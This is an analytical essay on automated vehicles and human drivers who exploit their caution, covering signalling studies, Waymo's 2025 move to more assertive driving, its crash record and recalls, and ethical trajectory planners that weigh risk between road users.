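The experiment is good evidence that people respond quickly when taking an AV's turn stops benefiting them, but it doesn't give operators a policy they could use on public roads. The other methods below either are meant to make drivers less likely to take the AV's turn in the first place or leave any punishment to the authorities.

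### Showing intent early

While the other driver is still deciding what to do, an AV can show that it is going to proceed. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023), in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*, tested this on a track where two parked cars left room for only one vehicle to pass. Their 24 participants drove their own cars towards what looked like an empty AV coming the other way. A person hidden in a car-seat costume drove it at about 10 to 12 km/h and timed the approach so that both cars reached the gap together, with neither having the right of way.

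A panel of lights on the front of the AV either stayed dark or showed one of two moving patterns, which the researchers had explained to participants beforehand. The hidden driver held a constant speed when the panel signalled that the AV would go and drove defensively when it signalled that the AV would yield.

| Signal | Participant waited | Participant went first |
|---|---|---|
| AV will go | 53 of 72 trials | 19 of 72 |
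| No signal | 40 of 72 | 32 of 72 |
| AV will yield | 8 of 72 | 64 of 72 |

(The paper's text reverses some of these results, but its table and its statistical model agree.)

Signalling that the AV would go raised the share of participants who waited from 56% to 74%. The display and the driving style changed together, so either could have caused the increase. Participants gave the display as the reason for about half of their decisions to wait. When the display was off, they relied mostly on the AV's speed, distance and position in the road. They expected the AV to go if it was in the middle and to wait if it kept to the side. Participants did not rate the AV as less considerate when it claimed the gap than when it showed no signal.

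Some participants ignored the signal on purpose. Of the 23 reasons participants gave for going first when the AV had signalled that it would go, 8 were that they wanted to test it. In two trials, the AV was already in the gap when the participant decided to insist on going first, and the hidden driver had to reverse. A signal therefore helps with drivers who are unsure what the AV will do, but much less with those who want to find out whether it will back down.

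At a merge, the equivalent of taking the middle of the road is starting to move over. The planner in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) begins a lane change, estimates whether the driver in the next lane intends to yield or pass, and completes the move only once that driver shows signs of yielding. The first sideways movement therefore shows the driver that the AV is trying to merge and tests whether the driver will yield.

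Making the AV's intention clear may not stop drivers from blocking it. Goto and Eder's participants rated the merging car's intention as about equally clear from every position, including the one close to them, where they blocked it more often. They apparently understood that the car was trying to merge and blocked it anyway, so more lights might not have helped.

A display could also appeal to drivers' sympathy. *Please, Go Ahead!* (Şahin Ippoliti, Trilck and colleagues, 2023) proposes this because AVs that avoid conflict are at a disadvantage when people don't treat them considerately. One participant in the bottleneck study liked the idea of a display showing that the AV was carrying a pregnant woman or someone running late. But operators would be tempted to exaggerate, and drivers would soon stop believing the display if it always showed that the passenger was late.

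### Using the horn

*Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016), a progress report from the Google project that Waymo later took over, says Google was teaching its cars to use the horn. Trusted Reviews' *Google has taught its autonomous cars proper honking etiquette* says the cars use two quiet pips to alert other drivers and one long, loud blast in urgent situations. Google's examples were a driver swerving into the car's lane or reversing out of a driveway with a poor view.

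In both examples, the horn warns someone who may not have seen the AV, and it is well suited to that. A driver who closes a gap on purpose already knows the AV is there. Honking might embarrass that driver, but it doesn't get the AV its place back. In the bridge game, the horn instead signaled to participants that they had done something wrong and would lose time for it in the next round. If an AV honks and then gives way as usual, drivers could learn that the horn has no consequences.

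The horn also disturbs people who aren't involved. In 2024, Waymo's cars woke people in San Francisco by honking at one another at 4 a.m. as they tried to park, according to Xataka On's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Have Suddenly Started Honking at Each Other*. A new feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions caused the honking. A fleet that honked whenever a driver took its turn could be much worse, especially at a busy merge. The case for using the horn against exploitation is weak without a test of the horn alone.

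### Leaving AVs unmarked

In 2016, Volvo planned to leave its self-driving test cars unmarked. Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars* reports that the plan covered the first 100 cars the company would test on London's main roads. Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at Volvo, expected people to challenge marked cars by braking harshly in front of them or getting in their way. He wasn't sure how drivers would react, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*. He thought marking only some of the cars would make a scientifically interesting comparison, but Volvo chose to mark none of them to be safe.

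Gap-acceptance tests have given conflicting results on how much drivers change their behaviour when they recognise an AV, but Reddy's simulator study suggests that they become bolder with defensive AVs and more careful with firmer ones. An AV that always yields is therefore better off unmarked. A label may help an AV that refuses to give up its turn, because drivers who have seen one do this will expect the next to do the same.

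Labelling has a drawback even for a firmer AV. Paschalidis and Chen cite a 2021 study by Lee and others in which drivers reacted more aggressively to the same events when the other vehicle was an AV. Drivers might therefore tolerate a firm merge by an unlabelled AV but resent it from a labelled one.

Other drivers also have good reasons to want to know which cars are automated. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* advises them to give driverless cars space, not to cut them off and not to follow them closely. It warns that a car may stop if its sensors detect something odd, and that drivers may then need to go around it safely. Drivers can follow this advice only if they recognise the car as driverless. A driver who knows that the car ahead may stop unexpectedly is also less likely to run into it, so disguising AVs to keep other drivers from pushing in front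 of them could make rear-end crashes more likely.

Leaving AVs unmarked can make it harder for drivers to single them out and exploit their caution, but most robotaxis are recognisable anyway by their roof sensors. For AVs that look like ordinary cars, this protection weakens as they become more common. Omitting labels makes most sense for a small test fleet that gives way easily. Labelling seems better for a large fleet that doesn't give up its turn, both for safety and because it lets researchers and the public see how the cars behave.

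### Reporting drivers from video

AVs film the traffic around them, so an operator could send the police a recording of any driver who illegally takes an AV's turn. Unlike the punishment in the bridge game, this doesn't require the AV to meet the driver again, and it delays nobody.

Operators already work with the police in other cases. Ars Technica's *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo stopped one of its cars in San Mateo, California, and called the police because two teenagers were drinking in the back and shooting gel beads from it. But the teenagers were passengers who had broken Waymo's rules for riders, and drivers of other cars haven't agreed to those rules.

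There is only indirect evidence that reporting would deter people from taking an AV's turn. With the fine in the earlier example, it would deter drivers only if they expected to be fined for more than 2% of the turns they took. If a fleet lost 1,000 turns a day, the police would have to fine more than 20 drivers a day, after checking each recording. Many cases would be hard to prove, because a driver who closes a gap at a merge may not have broken any law, and an AV that hesitates can look as though it is yielding.

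The loss of privacy, in contrast, is certain, because to catch a few drivers an operator would have to keep identifiable footage of many people who had done nothing wrong. The operator would also choose which clips to send, despite having an interest in the outcome. Software could do much of the selecting. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) lists a US patent application for a system that detects when people bully AVs. Automation would make reporting cheaper, but it would also make it easier to report thousands of drivers for trivial acts.

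An operator could reduce the harm by saving a clip only when another driver forced its car to brake hard, deleting it within days unless somebody decided to report it, and letting the accused driver see the whole recording. It could check whether its driving policy was working by counting lost turns, without storing number plates. With those limits, reporting seems justified for dangerous driving and threats, but not for the loss of one place in a queue.

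### When people harass an AV on purpose

The case for using video is stronger when people attack AVs. Stern's *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle* reports that police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its cars, recorded more than 20 incidents, including people throwing rocks at the cars and swerving towards them.

Moore and colleagues call deliberate harassment of AVs "griefing", a term from online gaming for deliberately spoiling the game for others. They prefer it to "bullying" because some of the behavior they saw was playful. In five studies over four years in three countries, they disguised an ordinary car as driverless, using fake sensors, "Driverless Vehicle" signs and a seat costume that hid the driver. Their companion abstract to *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) reports ten instances of griefing. The studies were about pedestrians, and Paschalidis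 and Chen note that only one case involved a driver testing the car.

The abstract doesn't include the total number of encounters, so we can't calculate a rate from the ten instances. Paschalidis and Chen cite a rate from a 2019 video analysis by Madigan and others, in which road users tested an AV about once every five hours. At that rate, a robotaxi operating 15 hours a day would be tested about three times daily, though the novelty of the vehicles may have raised the rate.

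Moore and colleagues propose untested design principles to counter griefing. They call the principles speculative and offer them to stimulate discussion. They count any behaviour that delays an AV as a potential problem, even if it isn't exploitation. Someone who steps in front of an AV out of curiosity may only want to see it react. A loud or dramatic response could encourage that person, whereas a dull one might let the interest wear off, though Moore and colleagues don't know how long that would take.

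Making people wait does not deter someone who wants the AV to stay where it is. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how people in San Francisco have exploited the way self-driving cars stop when somebody is close by. In 2024, one man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car carrying passengers, and vandals spray-painted another while three women inside screamed. The AV could move away if its path is clear, and its operator could call the police and give them the recording.

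## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

Displays, horns and police reports don't change how readily an AV gives way. In 2025, Waymo changed its robotaxis' driving policy, and they began to proceed in situations where they would previously have yielded.

### What excess caution costs

A hesitant robotaxi delays its own passengers first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes Jennifer Jeffries, a San Francisco resident who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars. One car waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Jeffries wouldn't take a Waymo downtown until the cars became more agile.

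People behind the robotaxi can together lose much more time than its passenger. If it stops for five minutes on a street where nobody can pass it, and 600 cars an hour arrive behind it, 50 cars will be waiting when it moves. If they then leave at a rate of 1,800 an hour, the queue takes another two and a half minutes to clear. The 75 drivers caught in the queue lose about 3 hours in total, compared with the passenger's 5 minutes.

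Some reported stops were much longer. One passenger described spending 50 minutes behind a cluster of Waymo's cars, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. In January 2023, a Waymo car stopped in a junction just before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff moved it. Waymo told Fortune that such events were infrequent for the distance its cars drove (*Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, 2023). When a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, robotaxis froze and blocked other cars, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Emergency services bear some of the burden too. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising AVs.

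An unexpected stop can also lead to a rear-end crash, but the crash-report analyses that Sun and colleagues cite don't show how many of the AVs involved had stopped without good reason. The individual cases above don't give a rate either, so the total harm from excess caution is unknown.

More assertive driving would solve only part of that problem. It helps a car that keeps yielding when it could fairly go, but not one whose software can't interpret the situation. In May 2026, about a year after the first reports of more assertive driving, Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) included one reader's complaint that the cars still froze or overreacted at minor obstacles and caused traffic jams.

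### What changed in 2025

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, documented the change and took the San Francisco Chronicle on a ride to see it. According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), he noticed that Waymo's cars were anticipating much more and driving much more assertively. For example, they now started rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing.

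David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviours, partly to shorten trips. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable," he said. He also said that company data, which SFist had not seen, showed the changes had made the cars safer. His point about predictability is plausible, because an AV's ambiguous stop misled the family crossing the street in the Copenhagen researchers' video.

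By December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, was telling Bindley that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", because the city gets so busy, and said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery lorry blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. A driver shouldn't cross the line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross it to get past the lorry, as most people would.

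Bindley told WUKY that when a Waymo car and another car used to reach a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go. Now, a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to take its turn. She and the people she interviewed also reported behaviour that is harder to defend. Only some of it is assertive in the sense used here:

| Reported behaviour | Did the AV have a fair claim? |
|---|---|
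| Going first at a four-way stop after arriving first | Yes, so this is assertive |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped lorry | Only if oncoming traffic leaves enough room |
| Setting off beside another car at a four-way stop to avoid waiting its turn | No, though it may not force anyone to brake |
| Starting to move before a pedestrian has finished crossing | Not to the space the pedestrian still needs |
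| Changing lanes without signalling | Perhaps, but other drivers get less warning |

A resident also passed on a friend's account of a Waymo that rolled through a stop. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely, and it denied deliberately making them bend rules.

In these reports, Waymo's managers did not name exploitation as a reason for the change. Ludwick and Margines spoke about busy streets, disruption, predictability and trip times, and the comparison of the cars to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him is Bindley's own. Eric Meyhofer of Uber, by contrast, complained in 2019 that drivers were bullying the company's cars. Waymo's new policy could still reduce exploitation, because a driver at a four-way stop can no longer be sure that the Waymo will wait. There is no evidence yet that it has done so, because neither manager said how often drivers took the cars' turns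 before or after the change.

Passengers and bystanders had mixed reactions. Jeffries now happily takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars. Marc Schreiber had just walked past the front of a Waymo in a crosswalk when it began to accelerate, and he preferred the old, law-abiding style. Cossette Drossler didn't want to sit behind a car making a full stop on an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust the software to judge when a shortcut was safe. These interviews are too few to show what most people think, but they show how the same change can save a passenger time and unsettle someone on foot.

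### The crash record

Waymo (2026) compared its cars' crash record over more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with that of human drivers. The analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, whoever was at fault, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Assuming the human figure is right, the true reduction is plausibly between about 79% and 85%, given the random variation in a count of 185 crashes.

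Waymo had reported similar results before it became known for assertive driving. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* gives a figure from October 2024, and Bindley gives one from December 2025. *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses* includes a December 2025 statement in which Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave another.

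| When Waymo reported it | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reported to police | 57% fewer |
| December 2025 | Serious injury or worse | 91% fewer |
| December 2025 | Injury to a pedestrian | Twelve times fewer, or about 92% |
| September 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| September 2026 | Serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| September 2026 | Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |

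The 57% and 82% can't be compared, because many crashes reported to the police injure nobody. The figures for serious crashes are more useful. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. If the 91% covers those first 100 million miles, and the human crash rate used for comparison stayed the same, Waymo's cars must have had about 97% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the next 170 million miles to average 95% over all 270 million. If firmer driving had made serious crashes much more common, we would expect a smaller reduction over those later miles.

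However, this calculation can't isolate the effect of assertive driving. Each data release combines new miles with old ones, and Waymo introduced the new style over several software updates, so no single date separates the two driving styles. Those updates also changed other aspects of the software, and the fleet expanded into new areas and onto freeways. If firmer driving raised the crash rate by 20% while other improvements cut it by a sixth, the overall rate would not change. Serious crashes are also so rare that a handful can shift the percentage.

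To separate these effects, Waymo would have to run both driving styles in the same city over the same months, with otherwise identical software. The existing record is good evidence that the cars did not become dangerous overall when they became firmer, but it doesn't show whether they would have been safer still without the change. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was more sceptical of the whole comparison in January, eight months before Waymo released its latest figures.

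### An illegal U-turn and passing school buses

Waymo's cars have also broken traffic rules without hitting anyone. In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, California, were discussing how Waymos had started to drive more like people when a Waymo made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. They pulled it over, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker.

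Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents, so the cause remains unknown. The software may have missed the sign, relied on a map that didn't include it, or been willing to break the rule to avoid a delay. Only the last explanation would have much to do with assertive tuning. The officers' account doesn't suggest that the car cut ahead of anyone.

The school-bus cases were more serious, and Waymo has explained some of them in detail. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street next to a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

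In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to features that stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

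The car gave up waiting in order to make room for someone else, which is almost the opposite of pushing in. But the aim of not obstructing traffic is close to the one Ludwick gave for making the cars firmer. The planner gave more weight to the penalty for being in the way than to the requirement to stay stopped. Any operator that makes its cars less passive by penalising them for blocking traffic risks the same mistake. The August release came while Waymo was making its cars more assertive, but the timing is only weak evidence of a connection, and Waymo didn't mention one.

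Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this fault between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars drove 2 million miles a week, which works out to about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, so even a long road test could easily have missed the problem. The company finished updating the affected cars on 17 November and recalled the software for 3,067 vehicles in December. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes in Austin, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* recounts that the city's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were running, but the company refused.

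The incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes one in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, but four human drivers went past. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, wrongly answered no, so the Waymo illegally passed the bus, and the driver behind it followed.

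In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also stresses that NHTSA has not yet reached a finding. The later incidents probably had several causes, and the Austin case shows that at least one was unrelated to assertive tuning.

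### Closed freeway lanes and police officers

Freeway construction zones caused the most trouble in 2026. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into roadworks. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the Phoenix cars had failed to recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, it said, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or both.

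The Phoenix cases were therefore failures of perception. Some of the Bay Area cars may have detected the cones but driven through them because the software ranked another hazard as worse. That would be an error in ranking risks, as with the school buses, but the purpose of entering the closed lane would have been to avoid a hazard, not to get ahead of other traffic.

Waymo updated its software and returned to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where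 people were working.

The department also considered an incident on 6 November, when highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so a crew could clear debris. As Potter describes the video, a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved across to close the gap. The Waymo then returned to its place in the queue.

Of all these failures, this one looks the most like assertive driving. Edging towards an opening to see whether other drivers will make room is a sensible way to merge at the end of a closed lane, but a car has no right to the opening at a police roadblock. A more deferential car might have stayed where it was, so more assertive tuning could have contributed, though neither Waymo nor the police have said that it did. The more basic problem was probably that the software didn't recognise what the officers were doing.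 Hogan takes this view in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, and admits being confused by the same police manoeuvre on first moving to California.

Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It was the second time that year that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company said it would use the pause to "evaluate our performance" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt at the Highway 101 construction site. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each appearing to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It has no fix yet for the problem with closed freeway lanes.

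The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This suggests a problem with perception, or with what the car should do when it loses sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. When it announced the recalls, it said it wanted to improve how its software handles closed lanes and hand signals, and it didn't present either recall as a retreat from assertive driving.

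### What the change means for pedestrians

More assertive driving requires other people to adjust, and pedestrians have the most to lose if they don't. In both the rolling start that Riggs observed and Schreiber's experience, the pedestrian had the right of way and was still in the car's path or had barely left it. Safety depended on the software correctly predicting that the person would keep walking, because someone who drops a bag or turns back for a child needs the space the car has begun to move into.

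However, people complained about Waymos at crossings before the 2025 reports, so the 2025 change can't account for every car that doesn't stop at one. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home. Waymo acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars interact with pedestrians. Some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, and others found them too aggressive around schools. A car can thus defer to drivers at a four-way stop and still fail to yield to somebody on foot.

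The injury figures also don't show that pedestrians have become less safe. Waymo's reported reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians was about 92% in December 2025 and 93% in September 2026. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl at low speed as she crossed mid-block near a school in Santa Monica. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* summarises federal investigators' preliminary account of the sequence of events. The inquiry continues, and so far there is no reason to blame assertive tuning for the crash.

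But crash figures are a poor measure of who gives way. If pedestrians learn that Waymos no longer wait as long for them, they may stay on the kerb or hurry across, and injuries could fall even as walking becomes less pleasant. This would follow from the payoff argument, since the side with more to lose from a collision yields more often. Waymo's cars record every crossing they approach, so the company could count how often people with the right of way stop, step back or start to run, and compare the counts before and after each change in driving style.

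## Who decides how much risk an automated car may take

When an AV takes a tighter gap at a merge, its passengers arrive sooner. If it misjudges the gap, the people hurt may include other drivers, their passengers and cyclists, who gained nothing from the merge. Human drivers also impose risks on strangers, but each one decides for a single car and shares the risk by riding in it. An AV's developers decide for thousands of cars, so a risk that is negligible in one merge can mean regular collisions across a fleet.

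### The case for waiting

The argument for deference runs as follows:

1. Waiting usually costs an AV's passengers only a few seconds.
2. Insisting on a place adds some risk of a crash.
3. People outside the AV bear part of that risk, though they haven't agreed to it and don't gain from it.
4. It is wrong to put people at risk of serious injury without their agreement in order to save somebody else a little time.

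The AV should therefore wait.

Waiting does little harm only if it is short, and it delays other road users as well as the passengers. When a robotaxi blocked a street for five minutes in the earlier example, the drivers queuing behind it together lost about 36 times as much time as its passenger.

The point about consent is also too strong as it stands, since a rule that required drivers to ask pedestrians for permission before passing them would end motoring. A more plausible view is that people accept some risk from one another's driving because they all benefit from being able to travel. This works fairly well for two drivers at a merge, since the one who makes room today will later need someone to make room for her, but less well for a child walking to school, who bears the risk and gets much less in return.

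The last premise is defensible in a weaker form, which requires the risk to be small compared with the benefit and no greater than necessary. Taken literally, the premise would forbid any trip that a driver could make more slowly. The weaker form limits how assertive an AV may be without requiring it to give way every time.

### The case for insisting

The opposing argument starts from fairness:

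1. When it is the AV's turn at a merge, the AV has a fair claim to the next place.
2. A driver who takes that place because she expects the AV to yield wrongs the people in the AV and those queuing behind it.
3. An AV that gives way too readily also endangers people, because they don't expect it to stop.
4. An AV can hold its place without exposing anyone to more risk than a careful human driver would.

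The AV should therefore hold its place.

The unfairness is real but small. If cars leave the roadworks at 1,800 an hour, losing one place in the queue delays a car by two seconds. That delay may justify the automated car continuing to edge forward against a pushy driver, but it hardly justifies a greater chance of injuring her. Her passengers and the people in the car behind, who have done nothing wrong, would share that risk.

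There is some evidence that unexpected caution can be dangerous. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes real and simulated collisions in which a Waymo slowed and stopped just before contact with a cyclist or pedestrian, perhaps contrary to that person's expectations. This is a reason to drive predictably, but not necessarily assertively. An AV that always stopped at the same point and clearly signalled that it was waiting would also be predictable, although drivers would exploit it.

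The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an AV can be firm without adding risk. Waymo's crash record is consistent with that claim but can't establish it.

Under both arguments, an AV may not force a driver to choose between yielding and crashing, but it may merge in a way that makes the driver behind ease off the accelerator. The arguments conflict over moves that save many people time at a very small risk of serious injury. For these moves, the argument for deference is stronger near pedestrians, who have more to lose and less to gain. Insisting is easier to defend between cars in slow traffic, where a mistake will usually damage only bodywork.

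### Should AVs drive more like people?

One way to reduce misunderstandings is to make AVs drive like everyone else. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) proposes that AVs should "merge into the local driving culture", and measures how people follow other cars and change lanes so that developers can program AVs to do the same. It suggests that because AVs drive so differently from the cars around them, they may be partly responsible even for crashes that were mostly the human driver's fault.

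Local driving culture includes speeding and tailgating. Ethicists who have studied mixed traffic argue that developers should copy only those human habits that are lawful and morally acceptable. They also want people to consider making human drivers more like automated vehicles, by fitting cars with speed limiters, alcohol locks or collision warnings.

A Canadian lorry driver who was ordered to use a speed limiter argued in court that this infringed his fundamental freedoms. The ethicists reply to this kind of objection that drivers have no legal or moral right to speed, so a limiter takes away only the physical ability to do so. They add that if AVs turn out to be much safer, people who still choose to drive themselves will owe others extra precautions.

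That is a good argument for speed limiters, but they wouldn't help the AV at the roadworks. The drivers who won't let it in are travelling at 36 km/h and may be sober. A device that made them leave a gap would help, but it would control their driving much more closely than a speed limiter does.

The same ethicists suggest keeping a person involved where software performs poorly. An AV stuck at the cones could ask its passenger or a remote assistant whether to push in. This is reasonable only if that person can judge the situation in time, and they can also be wrong, as the remote assistant who misidentified a school bus in Austin was. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) points out that critics have found that each of the proposed strategies damages some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability.

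Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) described following traffic rules as a moral baseline. They also wanted AVs to treat people equally and drive courteously, without threatening anyone. A developer can accept these principles and still not know what the AV should do when several drivers in a row refuse to let it in.

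### Dividing risk between road users

To use these ideas, a planner must be able to calculate them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that first generates many paths the AV could take over the next few moments. For each path, it estimates every road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

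Geisslinger and colleagues estimate harm from how suddenly a crash changes a person's speed. If a 2,000-kilogram AV travelling at 5 metres per second hits a stationary 80-kilogram pedestrian, their formula gives a change of 4.8 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.2 for the AV. The estimate also accounts for the angle and area of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It deliberately leaves out age and gender.

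The planner then applies five principles:

| Principle | Effect on the planner |
|---|---|
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rules out any path above a set risk, unless every alternative is also unacceptable |
| Bayes | Favours the lowest average risk |
| Equality | Favours similar risks for everyone |
| Maximin | Favours the path on which the worst possible injury is least severe, however unlikely it is |
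| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of people who created the danger |

Among the acceptable paths, it also weighs risk against travel time and comfort. If no path is acceptable, it considers only risk.

The principles can conflict. Suppose an AV is passing a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. If the AV keeps well away from the cyclist, its passenger, the oncoming driver and the cyclist each face a risk of 4 in a million. If it moves closer to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver each face a risk of 1 in a million and the cyclist faces 7 in a million. An AV that minimised only its passenger's risk would move closer. So would one that followed the Bayes principle and minimised total risk, which would be 9 in a million instead of 12. An AV that gave equal weight to the Bayes and equality principles would keep away, because doing so raises the average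 risk by 1 in a million but reduces the average difference between people's risks from 4 in a million to 0.

Geisslinger and colleagues propose the responsibility principle partly to deal with exploitation, such as a pedestrian running in front of an AV because she knows it will stop. The planner assigns responsibility by calculating where each road user could legally go. If a collision would happen somewhere the pedestrian could reach only by breaking a rule, the planner gives less weight to her risk.

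This wouldn't necessarily help at the roadworks, because a driver who closes a gap may not have broken any law. Where it did apply, it could be disproportionate, because it would expose someone to a greater risk of injury for delaying the AV by a few seconds. It would deter drivers only if they knew about it. The software also can't reliably tell why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a person who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

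Small errors in such a formula can matter a great deal. The printed formula averages the Bayes term over all road users, but not the deduction for responsibility. With two road users and a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.8, her risk would have a weight of −0.3 instead of 0.1, so this part of the cost would fall as her risk rose. This is presumably a slip, because the paper states that the planner should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

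The team compared its ethical planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, while the AV's own risk stayed similar. But in the crashes that occurred, the two planners caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. There were too few crashes to refute the approach, but this result makes its benefit less certain. The simulated road users didn't react to the AV, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

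They give the remaining principles equal weight as an example, and argue that society should choose the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between minimising the AV's risk and minimising the risk to another road user. People could then compare the results, but somebody would still have to choose whose risk to minimise.

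### Leaving it to the manufacturer

The company that writes the software now makes most of these choices. It knows how often its cars brake hard or lose their turn to other drivers, and it can correct a mistake across the whole fleet in one update. It also has to pay damages and loses customers if its cars hurt people.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how the company decided whether its software was safe enough to release. Among other checks, Waymo compared the software with human driving. It rejected several existing ways of setting a benchmark for human driving and tried to model a "nominal safe driver" in the conditions where its cars would operate.

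This sets a higher standard than a comparison with all drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. But it doesn't settle how assertive the car should be. Of two equally safe drivers at a four-way stop, one might always wave others through while the other always takes her turn. Waymo's researchers stressed in the same year that other road users must be able to interpret and predict what its cars do, which rules out erratic driving but allows either style.

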